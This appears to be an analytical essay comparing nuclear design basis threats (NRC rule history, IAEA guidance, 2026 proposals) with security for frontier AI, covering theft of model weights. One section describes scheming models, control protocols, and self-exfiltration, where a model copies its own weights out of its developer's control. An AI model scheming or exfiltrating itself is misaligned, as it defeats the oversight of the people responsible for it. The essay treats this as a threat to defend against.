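# Design Basis Threats for Frontier AI: Defining the Adversary That Security Must Defeat

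## What a design basis threat is, and what it would protect in AI

A design basis threat (DBT) is the official description of the adversary that an operator's own defences must be able to defeat. The term comes from nuclear security, where governments write DBTs for power reactors, fuel plants and stores of nuclear material. Engineers use a similar approach when they choose the flood or earthquake that a building must survive and design the walls to withstand it. A DBT specifies the attackers' training and equipment, how they might divide their forces, whether they are willing to die, and how much help they get from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has had DBTs in its regulations since 1979.

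Operators design their protection against a design basis threat, and regulators evaluate that protection against the same threat, according to the glossary of *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Operators and regulators therefore have at least a common standard when they disagree about whether a fence or a guard force is good enough.

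The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* divides adversaries into outsiders, such as terrorists and other criminals, and insiders. An insider is someone with authorised access who helps an attack, either passively by giving information or actively by taking part. The acts to prevent are sabotage and the removal of material.

### How one description fixes guards, barriers and tests

The NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) added a land vehicle bomb to the adversary that reactors had to defeat, along with a vehicle that brings attackers and their equipment close to vital areas. It also required reactor operators to install vehicle barriers. A barrier must stop a vehicle far enough away that the assumed explosion cannot wreck what lies behind it. An engineer can calculate that distance and an inspector can check it, but neither could judge whether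 a barrier was strong enough or in the right place without an assumed bomb.

The public text of the US rule, in the eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, doesn't specify the size of the bomb or the number of attackers. The details behind the rule are in a restricted companion, the adversary characteristics document.

Nuclear reactors staff and test their guard forces against the DBT. As NRC (2026) explains in a proposal to revise its security rules, reactors must currently have at least ten armed responders to carry out the site's plan against the DBT. Their security teams hold four tactical drills a year to show they can handle specific attributes of the DBT adversary. Every member of each shift also takes part in a yearly force-on-force exercise, in which a mock adversary team attacks the site to test its guards and plans.

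The proposal, published in June 2026, would loosen much of this. It would drop the fixed minimum of ten responders, cut the drills to two a year, and have each guard join a full exercise once every three years, though every site would still hold at least one such exercise a year. Reactors would still have to protect against the DBT, but each operator would have to work out how many responders it needs to defeat the adversary instead of starting from a number in the regulation. This would change how reactors meet the DBT without changing the adversary it describes. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a licensing rule of October 2026 as the first major change to reactor regulations to become final under the executive order behind both efforts, so the security proposal was still pending then.

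The IAEA recommends that states consider a DBT for the most dangerous category of nuclear material and for sites where sabotage could have high radiological consequences. For lesser hazards, a regulator can write a looser description of the threat, keep it to itself, and tell operators which measures to install. A DBT requires more skill, both from the regulator who writes it and from the operator who designs against it. The agency argues that this is worthwhile because protection can fit the particular site, with greater assurance that it is sufficient.

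### What a DBT is not

Officials select a DBT from a threat assessment, which is an intelligence-based survey of possible adversaries. The two are easy to confuse. The IAEA lists twenty attributes that the survey should cover for each threat, including motive, funding, weapons, computer skills, knowledge of the target and the chance of recruiting insiders. In the United States, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*, the commission monitors intelligence to decide how much physical protection is enough, and most of that analysis is not public.

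Officials use the survey's findings about the world to decide what an operator must do, and that decision is the DBT. They first discard adversaries who could not cause unacceptable harm or do not want to, then adjust the remaining ones for policy reasons. Under the IAEA's method, officials tend to assume greater capabilities to allow for gaps in the intelligence, and may assume lesser ones because of cost. Two governments with identical intelligence could therefore write different DBTs without either having misread the evidence. The existence of a group more capable than the DBT adversary also does not by itself show that the DBT is wrong, because officials may have known about that group and made someone else responsible for stopping it.

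The difference between a design basis threat (DBT) and an ordinary threat model matters more for AI, because AI developers already have threat models. In everyday security work, a threat model is a team's own account of what could go wrong with its system, who might cause it and how. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes a broader kind. Meta runs threat-modelling exercises with its own staff and, where appropriate, outside experts to identify scenarios in chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, and loss of control that could lead to catastrophe. It then assesses whether a model would contribute substantially to any of them. These exercises are useful, but they start from the harm a model might help cause, whereas a DBT starts from the adversary that a site's defences have to stop.

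The other difference is that a company can revise its own threat model whenever it likes, including when a defence turns out to be expensive, while a nuclear operator cannot revise a DBT. The IAEA does want regulators to consult operators about costs and local conditions before finalising the DBT. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, the think tank RAND (2024) accepts that companies need private threat models, since much of what goes into them is too sensitive to share, but worries that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. A DBT addresses this concern because the regulator chooses the adversary, rather than the team that has to build the defence.

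A DBT and threat modelling can work together. Under the IAEA's method, a regulator gives the operator a DBT, which fixes the attacker to plan against. The operator then models attack scenarios for the particular site, working out the likely pathways, how long each barrier would delay the attacker, and the chance that a sensor would detect the attack.

A DBT should describe an adversary whose traits could realistically occur together, not the worst possible attack. The IAEA warns against assembling one from the most extreme traits of several different groups. It also has the state decide how severe an attack the operator must be able to handle with its own defences. The state takes the main responsibility for anything more severe, called a beyond-design-basis threat, and plans its own response, with the operator helping where it can.

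A site can therefore meet its DBT in full and still fall to a stronger attacker. This is deliberate, but tolerable only if someone has actually taken responsibility for attacks that exceed the DBT. Even for attacks within the DBT, operators do not have to guarantee protection. The NRC has told them to defend against the DBT with "high assurance", but in 2016 its commissioners decided that this meant in practice the same as the "reasonable assurance" of safety regulation, and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. The NRC's 2026 proposal would write "reasonable assurance" into the rules.

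### Keeping model weights from thieves

Model weights are the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. They are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, and anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them against enormous quantities of data, so the finished file combines the results of the data, the computing power and the researchers' improvements to the method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of this and, by RAND's estimate, needs only the computing power to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

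*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes the same point about states. A rival that steals the weights can reproduce the model's capabilities without doing the research, and could erase a technological lead that may be years long. The developer also can't watch for misuse of a copy on someone else's machines or cut off its user, as it can with customers it serves over the internet.

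Unlike stolen nuclear material, a stolen copy of a model cannot be recalled. Stolen plutonium is missing from its store, and the police can look for it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and an owner who does notice cannot show that every copy is gone. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Defenders must therefore rely almost entirely on preventing the copy, because they can do little to undo it afterwards.

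A developer also has code, data and research ideas worth stealing, but one reason to focus on the weights is that they are easier to guard. The policy researcher Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a trillion-parameter model takes up a few terabytes, that data centres can limit how fast data leaves, and that almost nobody needs to handle the file directly. Customers, and even most researchers, can use a model by sending it questions. An algorithmic idea is harder to guard because an employee can remember it and pass it on in a sentence or two. RAND reaches much the same view of a model's architecture, because it is small and many staff need to know it.

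One objection to guarding weights is that a rival can get much of the benefit without them by training its own model on the outputs of the original, a technique known as distillation. Brundage, writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, replied that the effect was sometimes overstated and that an attacker would in some cases still want the weights themselves. The performance comparisons behind that reply are now old, but the argument for guarding weights requires only that some models have weights worth a serious effort to steal.

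A design basis threat for AI does not cover all models. RAND excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and notes that securing individual copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. Brundage adds that strict access limits slow research, which is a reason to reserve the strictest for a few systems. Nuclear regulators similarly sort their sites by consequence.

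### Guarding against the model itself

The second use concerns a model that works against the people who run it. A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. A control protocol is a set of monitoring measures and restrictions meant to keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is scheming. A developer can use one without first establishing that the model is scheming, just as a reactor operator can prepare for attackers without proof that any are coming. The IAEA likewise wants threat assessments to include credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated.

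Some writers on AI security already treat the model itself as a potential insider threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions, describes misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) as "a form of insider threat". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of AI companies' internal models, gives the example of such a model trying to remove itself from company systems. This is usually called self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

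The two uses overlap in self-exfiltration, because the weights get out whether a thief or the model itself takes them, and some of the same barriers would stop both. But securing the weights completely would not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that advanced systems will have many ways to affect the world without their weights leaving the developer's systems. In nuclear terms, the developer would have guarded against removal but would still have to consider sabotage.

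### Whether anyone has published a DBT for AI

As of early December 2026, no public document appears to set a DBT, under that name, for an AI developer. One web search and one search of research preprints for "design basis threat" together with AI weights found none. Two searches are weak evidence that none exists, and a government could have written one in secret, since much of the detail in nuclear DBTs is secret. Still, a public rule that bound the leading developers would be hard to miss.

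The closest existing equivalent to a design basis threat for AI comes from a RAND report. It ranks attacking operations by skill and resources into five categories, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) that aims to stop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes the report and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced nation-state operations. RAND wrote these descriptions to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary, but it has no power to require a company to defeat a particular attacker.

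Developers make that choice themselves in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that each policy commits its developer to securing the weights of more capable models against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". This is close to a DBT because it links the strength of the attacker to what is at stake. But no outside authority picks the adversary, holds the developer to defending against it, or takes responsibility for threats beyond it.

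The IAEA's nuclear method starts with assigning responsibilities, followed by assessing the threat, writing the DBT, using it in regulation and keeping it up to date. For a frontier AI developer, the first step would likewise be to settle who decides and who answers for attacks beyond the company's means. Only then could the responsible body survey the possible attackers and choose the adversary that the company must defeat. Someone would then have to describe the outsiders, the human insiders and the model itself, turn those descriptions into security requirements, test the defences against them, and revise all of this as attackers and models improve.

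## How the US nuclear rule was written and rewritten

In the United States, the NRC decides what attack a civilian reactor must be able to defeat. Its commissioners vote on the text of the rule, section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), which contains two DBTs. One is for radiological sabotage, an attack meant to release radiation, and generally applies to power reactors and to "Category I" fuel plants, which handle weapon-usable material. The other is for theft or diversion of that material and applies to the fuel plants. The two best-known changes to the rule, in 1994 and 2007, each followed an attack on the World Trade Center in New York.

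### From 1979 to the vehicle bomb

Private companies run American power reactors and pay for the guards, and the rule developed under that arrangement. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the official notice of the current rule, traces the use of private guards to a 1976 report to Congress. The agency had studied whether a federal force should protect nuclear plants and concluded that it would be no more effective than properly trained private guards. Relying on private guards limited the adversary in the rule from the start, because they may not use the most powerful military weapons.

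The NRC put its DBTs into regulation in 1979 and that year also began regular threat reviews with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, to check whether the DBTs still reflected actual threats.

The older wording, much of which survived until 2007, described a sabotage force of "several persons" who were dedicated and had military training. They had silenced automatic weapons and hand-carried explosives, and a knowledgeable insider might help them. The theft DBT described a "small group" that could split into two or more teams. The sabotage DBT had no such line, so as written it did not require reactor operators to prepare for more than one team.

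Two events in February 1993 led the NRC to adopt its vehicle-bomb rule in 1994. A man drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists exploded a van bomb beneath the World Trade Center. Together, the events suggested that someone could drive a bomb into a nuclear plant, although the driver at Three Mile Island had no bomb. The rule was oddly narrow, since it specified a four-wheel drive land vehicle.

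### Orders first, a public rule later

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC issued orders rather than wait for a new regulation. Orders bind the companies that receive them and can take effect at once. In February 2002, the NRC ordered reactor operators to plan for losing large areas of a plant to fire or explosion, and to look for weaknesses in their computer systems. It then reviewed intelligence on likely attackers and consulted the industry and federal, state and local agencies. On April 29, 2003, it issued orders that strengthened the DBTs themselves.

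Operators had to rewrite their security, guard training and contingency plans to match. According to the NRC, the results included larger guard forces, more patrols and posts, vehicle checks farther from the plant, closer coordination with police and the military, and stricter screening of employees. The specific adversary these measures were meant to defeat was not made public.

An advocacy group and Congress both pushed for a public rule. In July 2004 the group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, petitioned the NRC to raise the DBT to the level of the September 11 attackers, plus a margin of safety. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, which President Bush signed that August, required the NRC to start revising the DBTs by regulation and to consider twelve factors in doing so. The NRC published its proposal in November 2005.

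The act didn't require the NRC to write any of the twelve factors into the rule, and the agency relied on this when critics complained that some were missing. Several of the factors don't describe an attacker.

| Factor Congress listed | What the NRC did with it |
|---|---|
| 1. The events of September 11, 2001 | Added willingness to kill or die, and attacks by several groups |
| 2. Physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats | Added cyber attack; kept an existing line on incapacitating agents |
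| 3. Large numbers of attackers in coordinated teams | Added several groups and entry points; published no number |
| 4. Help from several employees | Removed wording that described the insider as one individual |
| 5. Suicide attacks | Wrote into the text a commitment it had long assumed |
| 6. Attacks by water and air | Added boats and waterborne bombs; left out aircraft |
| 7. Large explosives and modern weapons | Removed an apparent upper limit on weapons; added waterborne bombs |
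| 8. Attackers with expert knowledge of the plant | Added enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| 9. Fires, especially long ones | Treated fire as a result of an attack and dealt with it through orders |
| 10. Team attacks on spent fuel shipments | Issued a separate order and planned a separate rule |
| 11. Emergency planning around nuclear sites | Left it out of the DBT and revised emergency guidance |
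| 12. Theft or diversion of nuclear material | Kept a separate DBT for theft |

### What the 2007 rule added

The commissioners affirmed the final rule on January 29, 2007. The NRC published it on March 19, and it took effect on April 18.

The final rule's longest new passage covers how attackers might divide their forces. An operator must be able to defeat a single group entering at one point, several groups entering at several points, a mix of groups and lone attackers, and individuals who each enter separately. The draft had described attackers operating "as one or more teams", and some commenters worried that an operator might read this as a choice and prepare for only one team. In a 2005 licensing case about the Catawba plant in South Carolina, an NRC licensing board had found similar wording ambiguous. NRC did not concede the point, but it changed the text so that a plan that works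 against only one kind of attack would fail the rule.

The rule now also described attackers as willing to "kill or be killed" and as knowing which equipment or locations to target. They could arrive by water as well as land and could use a bomb in a boat. They could also time a bomb delivered by land or water to coincide with an assault by other attackers.

The NRC strengthened the rule partly by deleting words. The old text allowed weapons "up to and including" hand-held automatic weapons, and the new text says only "including", so automatic weapons became an example instead of the upper limit. The NRC also deleted "four-wheel drive" and the references to an insider as "an individual". As a result, operators learn less from the public rule about the adversary's limits, and the NRC can assume heavier weapons, other vehicles or more than one insider without changing the regulation again.

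Cyber attack was the only wholly new element added between the proposed and final rules. The regulation describes it only as "a cyber attack", but NRC's explanation described an attacker who exploits weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, lock out users, or stop the equipment that the computers control. The public text does not specify this attacker's training, resources or tools, though it does for the gunmen. AI developers mainly face digital theft, so someone writing a DBT for AI could borrow the form of the American rule but would find almost no public model for the cyber attacker, the part that matters most.

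The rule changed little for existing operators. The NRC's analysis found that they would not have to alter their approved security plans, because the 2002 and 2003 orders had already imposed the same requirements. The rule extended those requirements to future plants, which the orders had not covered. It also made public, four years after the 2003 orders, a general description of the kind of attacker the plants were preparing for.

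### How many attackers

According to press accounts and outside critics, the design basis threat for sabotage was about three attackers with help from one insider before 2001, and perhaps five or six attackers after the 2003 orders. The official figures are restricted.

The public text doesn't establish how many attackers the rule assumes. "Several persons" could mean three, but if a group means at least two people, an adversary that can attack in several groups must have at least four members. One commenter asked the NRC to define a team as at least two people, and it did not.

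Some commenters wanted the rule to assume an attacking force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11, and others asked for protection against up to two dozen attackers. The NRC replied that it was not obvious how to count even the 2001 attacks. The government's terrorism report for that year described four separate but coordinated hijackings, the largest of which involved five people, while the FBI treated them as one act by four teams, or 19 people in total.

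The agency did explain how it reached its own number. Its staff looked at the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the few very large ones, and compared the results with earlier studies to see whether groups were growing. They separately examined the few known attacks on guarded sites and the manuals terrorists used to train for armed assaults. Law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part.

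A statistical analysis is a reasonable way to start because it can show how often groups of a given size attack. But it leaves open the main decision, which is how rare an attack must be before a reactor operator may rely on someone else to defend against it. The NRC published neither the distribution nor the cutoff it chose.

### What the public asked for

The NRC received 919 comments from about 903 individuals, 13 citizen groups, a county, a utility and two industry groups. About 820 of the comments were about aircraft. The people who sent these asked the NRC to consider "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from a reactor and break up an airliner before it hit. The NRC rejected the shields because it believed plants' existing measures for limiting the damage from a strike were sufficient. It left active defence, such as anti-aircraft weapons, to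 the military and other federal agencies.

Other commenters wanted the DBT to include larger explosives or several insiders, or to be tailored to each plant's location and nearby population. The NRC answered that comparable plants should all defend against the same adversary, and that each operator should address local conditions in its security plan. Some wanted the DBT to cover research reactors that held highly enriched uranium. The NRC kept those reactors exempt because it considered their fuel hard to handle and the risk to the public low.

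Industry representatives, by contrast, argued that the DBT must not exceed the largest threat a private company could reasonably defend against, and that anything larger was the job of national defence. The NRC adopted much the same standard.

According to the NRC's summary, public comment led to one specific change, the explicit mention of cyber attack, which one commenter had requested. The request was easy to grant because Congress had told the agency to consider cyber threats and operators were already under orders to address them. The aircraft campaign had hundreds of times as many supporters, but it would have required something new and expensive.

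### A public rule and a restricted annex

Restricted adversary characteristics documents supplement the public rule with details such as specific weapons and ammunition. They contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified security information, and only people with clearance and a need to know may read them. The NRC may revise them after one of its threat reviews without a new rulemaking, as long as the changes stay within the scope of the public text.

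Secrecy helps because a group that knew exactly how many attackers and how large a bomb a plant had planned for could bring slightly more. The NRC can also respond to new intelligence much faster by issuing orders than by writing a regulation. The 2003 orders came about 19 months after September 11, while the public rule took five and a half years.

Critics called the result secret rulemaking. They argued that it broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and take comments on them. In their view, the public had been able to comment only on an outline, because the NRC could change the specifics without telling anyone. Industry representatives similarly complained that the restricted details shape the design of a plant's defences, and asked the NRC to make the documents containing them formally part of the rule so that changes would go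 through a proper process.

The NRC answered that the public text contained every legal requirement, that the restricted documents were only guidance, and that making them part of the regulation might force their disclosure. It also pointed out that members of the public had suggested numbers of attackers, sizes of bombs and types of weapons without seeing those documents. The public could comment properly on the kinds of attack, but had to guess at their strength, since someone who proposed a dozen attackers could not know whether the NRC already assumed more than that or far fewer.

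Access to the restricted documents was also uneven. Before the original comment deadline, the NRC showed drafts of them to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. It said that these readers had clearance and a need to know, and that it received no private comments on the rule from anyone. Operators need the details to design their defences, but the companies that would pay to defend against a stronger adversary had access that people living near the plants did not.

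According to the NRC, the sabotage and theft DBTs have the same legal requirements, but the restricted documents for each differ on how operators should comply. An outsider can't tell from the regulation whether a plant with bomb material must prepare for a stronger attack than a power reactor, or how much stronger.

The NRC accepted that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and said it had not done so in writing the rule. But it added that the restricted documents and other guidance may consider the relative cost of different ways to comply. In principle, this affects how a site defends itself and not the strength of the attacker it must defend against, but outsiders have to trust the NRC to keep the two separate.

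The NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007) records that four commissioners approved the rule and Commissioner Gregory Jaczko approved it in part and disapproved it in part. The agency published the vote sheets and pages of the draft that commissioners had edited, so anyone can check the split vote and compare the draft with the final notice. The draft called the adversary's secret capabilities "indeed substantial", but in the final notice the NRC said only that it believed they were appropriate.

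A partial dissent matters more than usual when most people can't examine what the majority approved. Congress and the public can learn from it that someone with access to the details was not fully satisfied with the rule, though it doesn't prove that the adversary was too weak. If the NRC revises only the restricted documents, the public may not learn of any such disagreement. The NRC agreed that future changes to those documents would need a documented evaluation, but it did not promise to publish one.

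Congress added another check in the 2005 act, which requires the NRC to report every year on its mock attacks, with a classified version and a public one. Elected officials can learn how plants perform against the adversary whose details are restricted, while the public gets a general account. An AI regulator would have similar reasons to withhold details, since RAND found that companies' threat models contain too much sensitive information to share. It would need people outside both the agency and the companies who could read the withheld details and object to them.

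### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The latest round of changes began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. The order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, including by making its reactor security rules less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks".

In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and of an underground waste repository, partly because the order had changed its priorities, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). In March it completed Part 53, a licensing framework for new kinds of reactor, which Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* says includes graded security requirements. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported that in April the commissioners voted for the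 NRC to stop leading mock attacks on power plants by 2028 and instead observe while the operators lead them.

The main security proposal came on June 23, 2026, and would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and reduce the number of drills. The NRC describes no revision of the adversary in its discussion of the physical security changes, and under the redrafted requirements reactor operators would still have to protect against the DBT "as stated in § 73.1". But the proposal would change which sites have to meet the DBT and what they have to prevent.

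At present, reactor operators must protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent any release of radioactive material above set dose limits. The NRC proposed the change because some new designs have no conventional core to damage.

Each operator would then look for what NRC calls "achievable target sets". A target set is a combination of equipment and operator actions that attackers would have to defeat to cause a release. It counts as achievable if the DBT adversary could disable it, staff could not correct the situation in time once the attackers could no longer interfere, and the result would be an irreversible release above the dose limits. An operator that showed its plant had no achievable target sets, without relying on guards, alarms or emergency action by staff, would be exempt from the rest of the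 main physical security section. Other rules, such as those on cybersecurity and staff access, would still apply where relevant.

Until now, the DBT has mainly determined how strong a reactor's defences must be. Under the proposal, it would also help determine whether some plants need those defences at all. The idea is sensible, because a reactor that releases little radiation even after a successful attack may not need a large guard force. But it also makes the restricted details more important. If the adversary characteristics documents assumed somewhat smaller explosives, the assumed attackers could become unable to destroy a target, and a plant could gain an exemption without the public seeing any change.

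Operators that store spent fuel outside the protected area of a working reactor could drop the DBT requirement more simply, by switching to rules written for such sites that do not include it. The NRC argues that the risk there is much lower because the storage casks are heavy and there is no running reactor.

The proposal would also relax the handling of Safeguards Information, which includes part of the restricted description of the adversary. Current rules confine the files to standalone computers. The NRC considers this too strict for unclassified material and describes the DBT as focused on attackers who don't work for a state. Under the proposal, staff could view the information on networked computers that meet federal security standards, and discuss it using approved commercial encryption without first asking the NRC to review the product.

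Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC announcement that the existing regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised reactor security, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the plan was clearly meant to save reactor owners money and would let them dramatically weaken their defences.

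The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. That estimate covers the whole package, including changes to drug testing. The savings alone don't show that plants would become less secure, since the NRC may be right that some requirements add cost but little security. A fixed minimum number of guards is a crude measure, but an inspector can check it by counting. If operators choose their own number, someone has to find out when they have chosen too few, and the NRC is giving operators the lead in the exercises best suited to show it.

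On July 17, 2026, the agency released a notice, *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that extended the original July 27 deadline for comments. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Reactor operators must still defeat the adversary described in the 2007 rule, with the numbers and weapons that the restricted documents currently specify.

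## Choosing the adversary an operator must defeat

Most of the analysis behind the American DBT is restricted, so outsiders can't see how officials chose that adversary. A 2021 IAEA guide, which replaced one from 2009, gives a general procedure for making such a choice. The procedure doesn't bind governments, but it breaks the choice into separate decisions, several of which officials have to justify in writing.

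### Surveying the threat

A government starts by deciding which agencies will do what. According to the IAEA, the survey of possible adversaries should draw on intelligence and security agencies, police, the armed forces, the interior and foreign ministries, computer security centres and the nuclear regulator. Different bodies may lead different steps. The IAEA's earlier guidance, from 2009, recommended that the security regulator develop the DBT as well as apply it, because the regulator best understands how the DBT affects protection at the sites. It added that the agencies need one another because intelligence analysts may have little experience of nuclear sites, while regulators who know the sites well may never have assessed a threat.

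Operators report local threats and past attacks and comment on proposed requirements, but they do not decide.

The IAEA tells analysts not to rely on a single source, and to look for parallels in threats to other critical infrastructure. They should judge each source's technical expertise as well as its trustworthiness, since an honest informant may still misunderstand what they saw. Analysis usually exposes gaps, so the analysts go back for more information. The finished survey describes adversaries but leaves out attack scenarios.

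The twenty attributes that analysts record include some that are easy to overlook, such as an adversary's persistence, its influence over staff and its network of local sympathisers. The entry for computer skills covers the ability to hide an attack's origin or make it look like someone else's work.

The guide also contains a model DBT, which is essentially a form. It has columns for armed and unarmed adversaries, with blanks for their number, funding, tactics and insider help. The cyber section covers whether attackers use standard software, malware or tools they developed themselves, whether they can tamper with the supply chain, and whether they can keep attacking over a long period. It also covers whether their insider is an ordinary user, an administrator or an outside vendor. The form would be more useful for describing a thief of model weights than the American rule, which mentions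 a cyber attack without giving details.

### Narrowing it down

Officials first ask which adversaries are capable of causing unacceptable harm. The IAEA tells them to ignore the site's existing defences. If they dropped an attacker from the DBT because a wall already stopped that attacker, the operator could later remove the wall, since nothing in the DBT would call for it. In 2009 the IAEA expected this step to eliminate only the weakest adversaries.

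Next, officials consider motive and intention. They may drop an adversary who has neither, but the IAEA urges caution when that adversary is highly capable, because the evidence about its intentions may be poor. They should record why they excluded anyone and reconsider if new information arrives. This advice would matter a great deal for AI, because a foreign intelligence service might have the skill to steal a model and no known plan to do so, but it would try hard to hide any plan it had.

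Officials then sort the remaining adversaries into types and adjust their abilities for policy reasons. They consider how much society spends to guard explosives, chemicals or biological agents that could do comparable harm, and whether neighbouring countries trust the state's protection. The IAEA's 2009 guide warned that concern about cost should not lead officials to understate the threat, although it could affect whether the state or the operator dealt with it. The newer guide omits this warning. The distinction is a good one because officials can assign an attacker to the government when the defence is too expensive for a company, but nobody will prepare for the attacker's actual abilities if officials understate them.

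Under the 2021 guide, officials also tailor the description to a site's location, design and local threats, a step the NRC rejects. Finally, the lead authority takes comments from other agencies and affected parties. The IAEA gives that authority the final decision and responsibility for the result.

For lesser hazards, the IAEA uses a looser description called a representative threat statement. Officials develop it in much the same way as a design basis threat, but with less rigour and perhaps fewer organisations, and they don't tailor it to a particular site.

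The IAEA nevertheless suggests considering a full DBT for a lesser hazard when someone is known to want to attack, when someone highly capable has unknown intentions, or when the information is too poor to be confident either way. Poor information is therefore a reason to do more work, because a rough description could easily miss an adversary. In 2009 the IAEA also said that a shortage of money or expertise should not stop a government from writing a DBT where it needs one. A government worried about theft of AI models might well have little evidence about attempted thefts and few officials who could analyse it.

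### Where the operator's duty ends

The hardest decision is how strong an attacker the operator must handle alone. The IAEA's 2009 guide sets two thresholds in the range of possible attacks. Operators are mainly responsible for protecting against attacks up to the lower threshold, which is the design basis threat (DBT), and the state is mainly responsible for those between the two thresholds. Nobody develops specific protection against attacks above the upper threshold, although existing defences might still help.

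The 2021 guide omits the upper line and tells the state to develop measures against threats beyond the DBT. The older version is more candid, because no government protects against every conceivable attack, and the upper line at least makes officials decide where protection ends.

The NRC puts the lower line at the largest adversary that a private security force can "reasonably be expected to defend" against. Its main reason is that it considered a DBT unreasonable if operators could defeat it only with weapons their guards cannot legally have.

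Several commenters on the 2007 rule asked what "reasonably" meant and where the government's duty began. The NRC declined to give detailed criteria because it thought they would restrict its judgment, and it called a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred that operators and government agencies plan a combined response, and it expected guards who met a stronger force to keep fighting, though less effectively.

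Cooperation is useful, and a plant and a police force can each know the minimum they must provide while still helping each other beyond it. If neither knows its minimum, each may count on the other for more than it can provide.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that later challenged the rule in court, argued that the scope of the DBT should not depend at all on what private guards can reasonably defeat. The NRC acknowledged that private forces might gain better means of response, which could make it reasonable to raise the DBT. Its test could therefore have the odd result of making the official adversary stronger because guards had improved, even though the real attackers had not changed.

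Some commenters instead concluded from the test that federal forces should take over if private guards could not stop certain attacks. The NRC replied that it had no power to arrange this and did not want it. It estimated that a federal force would need more than 7,000 new employees and might cost over $1 billion a year. It also worried that in an emergency, the people running the reactor and the people defending it would answer to different bosses. The NRC would also be providing security, when its job was to regulate security independently.

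### Enemies of the state

An older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses reactor operators from defending against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted it in 1967 amid concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida.

A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. According to Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall's opinion for the court in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the later lawsuit about aircraft, the *Siegel* court accepted that designing reactors to survive the full range of modern weapons was impracticable. It also accepted that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack, so the country's military and internal security forces must provide the basic protection.

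The nuclear industry has tried to apply the rule more broadly. When the NRC proposed vehicle barriers in the 1990s, the industry argued that 50.13 exempted operators from building them. Hall's opinion explains that the NRC rejected this argument because building a vehicle barrier is far more practical than defending against a missile.

After September 11, commenters asked whether a group like al-Qaeda counted as an enemy of the state. If it did, operators might not have to defend against the attackers who had prompted the new DBT. The NRC answered that the DBT describes what attackers can do, regardless of their identity, nationality or sponsor. Operators must therefore defeat any attacker whose abilities fall within the DBT, even one backed by a government. Attackers with greater abilities are beyond the DBT whether or not a government supports them.

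This is the better way to write such a rule, because guards can see a truck approaching the fence but not who paid for it. The argument applies even more strongly to computer intrusions, because a company may need months to work out who was responsible, if it ever does. A duty that depended on the intruder's nationality would be impossible to carry out while the intrusion was happening.

### The dispute over aircraft

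Aircraft were the hardest case for the NRC's test. Private and government studies after 2001 found that reactors had not been designed to withstand the impact of a large airliner. In Hall's opinion, the worst case was serious core damage or even a total meltdown, although several safety systems would have to fail for that to happen.

The NRC gave practical reasons for leaving active defence to the military and other federal agencies. A plant would have very little time to determine that an airliner was hostile and get permission to fire, and the wreckage or a stray missile could hit the surrounding community. The agency pointed instead to stronger cockpit doors, better passenger screening and military air patrols. In March 2006 it held an exercise with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to confirm who would do what in an attack.

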